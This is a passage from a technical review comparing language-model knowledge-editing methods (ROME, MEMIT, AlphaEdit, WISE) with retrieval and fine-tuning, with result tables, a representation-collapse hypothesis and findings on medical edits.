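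On Llama 2 7B, ROME, the corrected ROME and MEMIT all collapsed within the first few hundred edits. WISE avoided collapse, but its accuracy fell to that of the unedited model within 10,000 edits.

Thede and colleagues compared these editors with retrieval, which doesn't change the model. They stored every new question and answer in a database and put the two entries closest to a user's question into the prompt. Accuracy on the edited questions was nearly perfect, as expected, because the database contained them. The models also correctly answered 79% of rewordings and 66% of versions written in the voice of a character such as a pirate or a detective.

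Retrieval hardly helped with two-step questions. For example, the dataset includes the facts that the podcast got its name from the iPod and that Apple makes the iPod. A question that joins them doesn't mention the iPod, so a search for similar questions easily misses the second fact. The search found both facts in only 10% of cases, and even then the models rarely combined them. ROME has a similar problem when a question leaves out the subject of the edit. Accuracy on rewordings of older facts also declined as the database grew, because the search had to pick out the right entries from more irrelevant ones.

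Ordinary fine-tuning also did better than the specialized editors. Thede and colleagues trained a small LoRA module on each interval's questions. This worked well for about the first 100,000 facts, but then the model began to forget. When they blended the module's new weights with its old ones after each interval, accuracy held up over the whole sequence.

The comparison favors fine-tuning in one respect, because LoRA made ten passes over tens of thousands of facts at a time, while ROME writes facts one by one. The results also cover only older editors. UltraEdit and StableEdit have since reached 500,000 edits on the same dataset with reliability around 70%, by their developers' measurements.

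### Retrieval against every editor

Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison with retrieval in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*. They tested nine methods that change or add weights, plus GRACE and a retrieval method called SCR (Selective Contextual Reasoning), on six models with up to 14 billion parameters. They varied the number of edits from one to a whole dataset, and the kind of knowledge from single facts to events. The models generated their answers freely, and a larger model judged them. Its verdicts matched those of human judges in 96% of 250 sampled cases.

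The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B after sequential editing on the full zsRE set. The last column covers questions whose answers depend on the new fact, such as those that reverse the relation.

| Method | Reliability | Generalization | Locality | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 2.7% | 2.4% | 14.3% | 3.7% |
| ROME | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| MEMIT | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| WISE | 2.8% | 2.5% | 10.3% | 2.4% |
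| GRACE | 60.3% | 2.7% | 10.9% | 3.3% |
| AlphaEdit | 69.5% | 55.5% | 8.4% | 8.6% |
| SCR | 84.4% | 75.6% | 16.0% | 46.4% |

As in the tests of StableEdit, locality here is evidently based on how many unrelated questions the model answers correctly, rather than how many of its answers stay the same. After editing with AlphaEdit, the model answered about two fifths fewer of these questions correctly.

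Ren and colleagues write that retrieval did better than all the weight editors under every condition, which is true of the average over the measures but not of each measure. When they edited Qwen3-14B one fact at a time, ROME had a reliability of 68.5% and SCR, the retrieval method, had 49.3%. SCR's reliability rose to 85.4% when it had to search the whole set of facts, even though that should have been harder.

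The gap between AlphaEdit and SCR was also wide for events, such as the founding of a company, including its location and first chief executive. After sequential editing, Llama 3.1 correctly answered 14.2% of questions about the events' consequences with AlphaEdit and 53.0% with SCR. But SCR had an advantage because it received the full description of each event, while the weight editors received separate facts that GPT-4o had extracted from it.

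Ren and colleagues also edited a version of Llama 3.1 8B that DeepSeek had trained to reason before answering. Its average score on five mathematics tests fell from 53.5% to 50.7% after ten ROME edits and to zero after 100. MEND reduced it to zero within ten edits. AlphaEdit left it at 53.1% after 100 edits, which is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that weight editing consistently damages a model's core abilities.

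An edit to this model could make the new answer the most likely next token, but when the model reasoned first, it often returned to the old fact. Sometimes it invented an explanation to reconcile the two. Short-answer tests cannot detect this problem, which is good evidence that an edit can override an answer without replacing the knowledge behind it. By contrast, when Slocum and colleagues implanted false facts with synthetic documents, longer reasoning rarely led the model back to the true ones.

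### Collapse of the representation space

Ren and colleagues hypothesize that the model's internal vectors vary a great deal along some directions and hardly at all along others. A small edit can then be enormous relative to the normal variation along a direction in which they hardly vary, which would explain the damage. They call this the dimensional collapse hypothesis in the paper and the Representation Space Collapse Hypothesis in the conference abstract.

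To measure this, they collect the vectors that a layer produces for $n$ texts, subtract the average, and find the main directions of variation. If $\sigma_k$ is the singular value for direction $k$, the vectors' typical size along it is $\sigma_k/\sqrt{n}$. When an edit moves a vector by $c_k$ in that direction, the relative change is

$$R_k = \frac{\sqrt{n}\,|c_k|}{\sigma_k}$$

For example, a shift of 0.01 gives $R_k = 0.001$ where the typical size is 10, but $R_k = 10$ where the typical size is 0.001. If many edits cause shifts in the same direction, $R_k$ grows in proportion to the number of edits.

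In every layer listed for Llama 3.1 8B, the largest singular value was at least four million times the smallest. The collapse looks much milder when measured by effective rank, which is roughly the number of directions in real use. Effective rank was still 76% to 80% of the maximum in layers 5 to 25, and fell to 25% only in the last layer.

The link between $R_k$ and damage is weaker still. After a single edit to the DeepSeek model, the average $R_k$ in layer 20 was 349 for ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, and nearly all of it came from one direction. The three methods' averages also matched to three digits in four other layers. $R_k$ therefore cannot explain why 100 ROME edits destroyed the model's reasoning when 100 AlphaEdit edits did not.

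Over longer sequences of edits, higher values correlated with lower reliability for ROME and MEMIT, but some correlation is expected because both quantities change as edits accumulate. AlphaEdit showed no significant correlation.

The noise experiments behind REVIVE also count against Ren and colleagues' account, because disturbing a weight matrix's weakest directions did little or no harm. But the REVIVE study analyzed weight matrices and theirs analyzed internal vectors, so the two don't strictly contradict each other. Ren and colleagues also say that a weak direction isn't necessarily important, and they present their account as a hypothesis that others could refute.

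### Medical edits and losses elsewhere

In *Beyond Memorization*, Chen, Luo and colleagues (2025) took medical exam questions that each model had answered wrongly and edited the right answers into the model. Most methods succeeded on fewer than half of the questions. On one exam with four options per question, Llama 3.1 8B answered 43.9% correctly after AlphaEdit edits and 28.3% after MEMIT edits, while guessing would give about 25%. Results improved when the model first used a reference text to write an explanation of the answer and the editing method then wrote that explanation into the weights.

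They also tested abilities outside medicine after 100 sequential edits, using two multiple-choice benchmarks (HellaSwag and TruthfulQA) and two that require the model to produce its own answer (TriviaQA and GSM8K).

| Test | Unedited | AlphaEdit | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3.1 8B** | | | |
| HellaSwag | 79.2% | 78.5% | 25.9% |
| TruthfulQA | 54.1% | 54.9% | 47.9% |
| TriviaQA | 51.9% | 48.4% | 0% |
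| GSM8K | 77.9% | 76.5% | 0% |
| **Qwen2.5 7B** | | | |
| HellaSwag | 80.4% | 80.0% | 77.6% |
| TruthfulQA | 64.7% | 63.2% | 56.5% |
| TriviaQA | 32.4% | 35.3% | 21.8% |
| GSM8K | 81.9% | 83.6% | 1.1% |

After editing with MEMIT, Qwen lost less than three points on HellaSwag but almost all its ability to solve arithmetic problems. A tester who relied on HellaSwag would have concluded that the edits were nearly harmless. The ruined Llama model wrote random punctuation but still scored 47.9% on TruthfulQA. Li and colleagues had seen a smaller gap between tests in Llama 2, where arithmetic declined well before the MMLU score did.

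AlphaEdit largely preserved these four abilities but not knowledge close to the edits. On the medical subjects in MMLU, accuracy dropped by 28.3% in Qwen and by about 9% in two Llama models. The Llama models lost only about 3% on other subjects. This pattern would result if edits affected similar facts more than unrelated ones, and a test of general abilities alone would not have revealed it.

### The reply from editing researchers

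Researchers who edit weights answer that retrieval has drawbacks too. *SUIT* (2025), a paper that proposes a new editing method, argues that external memories in general need more memory and search time with every stored edit, which limits how far they can scale. In tests by Thede and colleagues, the slowdown was moderate, with answering taking at most twice as long after all 506,035 entries. Ren and colleagues also found SCR slower at answering than an edited model, though much faster at taking in a new fact.

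Chen and colleagues left retrieval out of their comparison for a different reason: it does not change what the model has stored. Whether this matters depends on the purpose of the edit. A company that only wants current answers from its own service can connect the model to a database. But a developer who releases the weights cannot make others use the database, and without it the model will give the old answer.

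Yang and colleagues also excluded retrieval, although they expected it might do better on their questions. They still consider weight editing worth pursuing, and Ren and colleagues say their results do not justify abandoning it.
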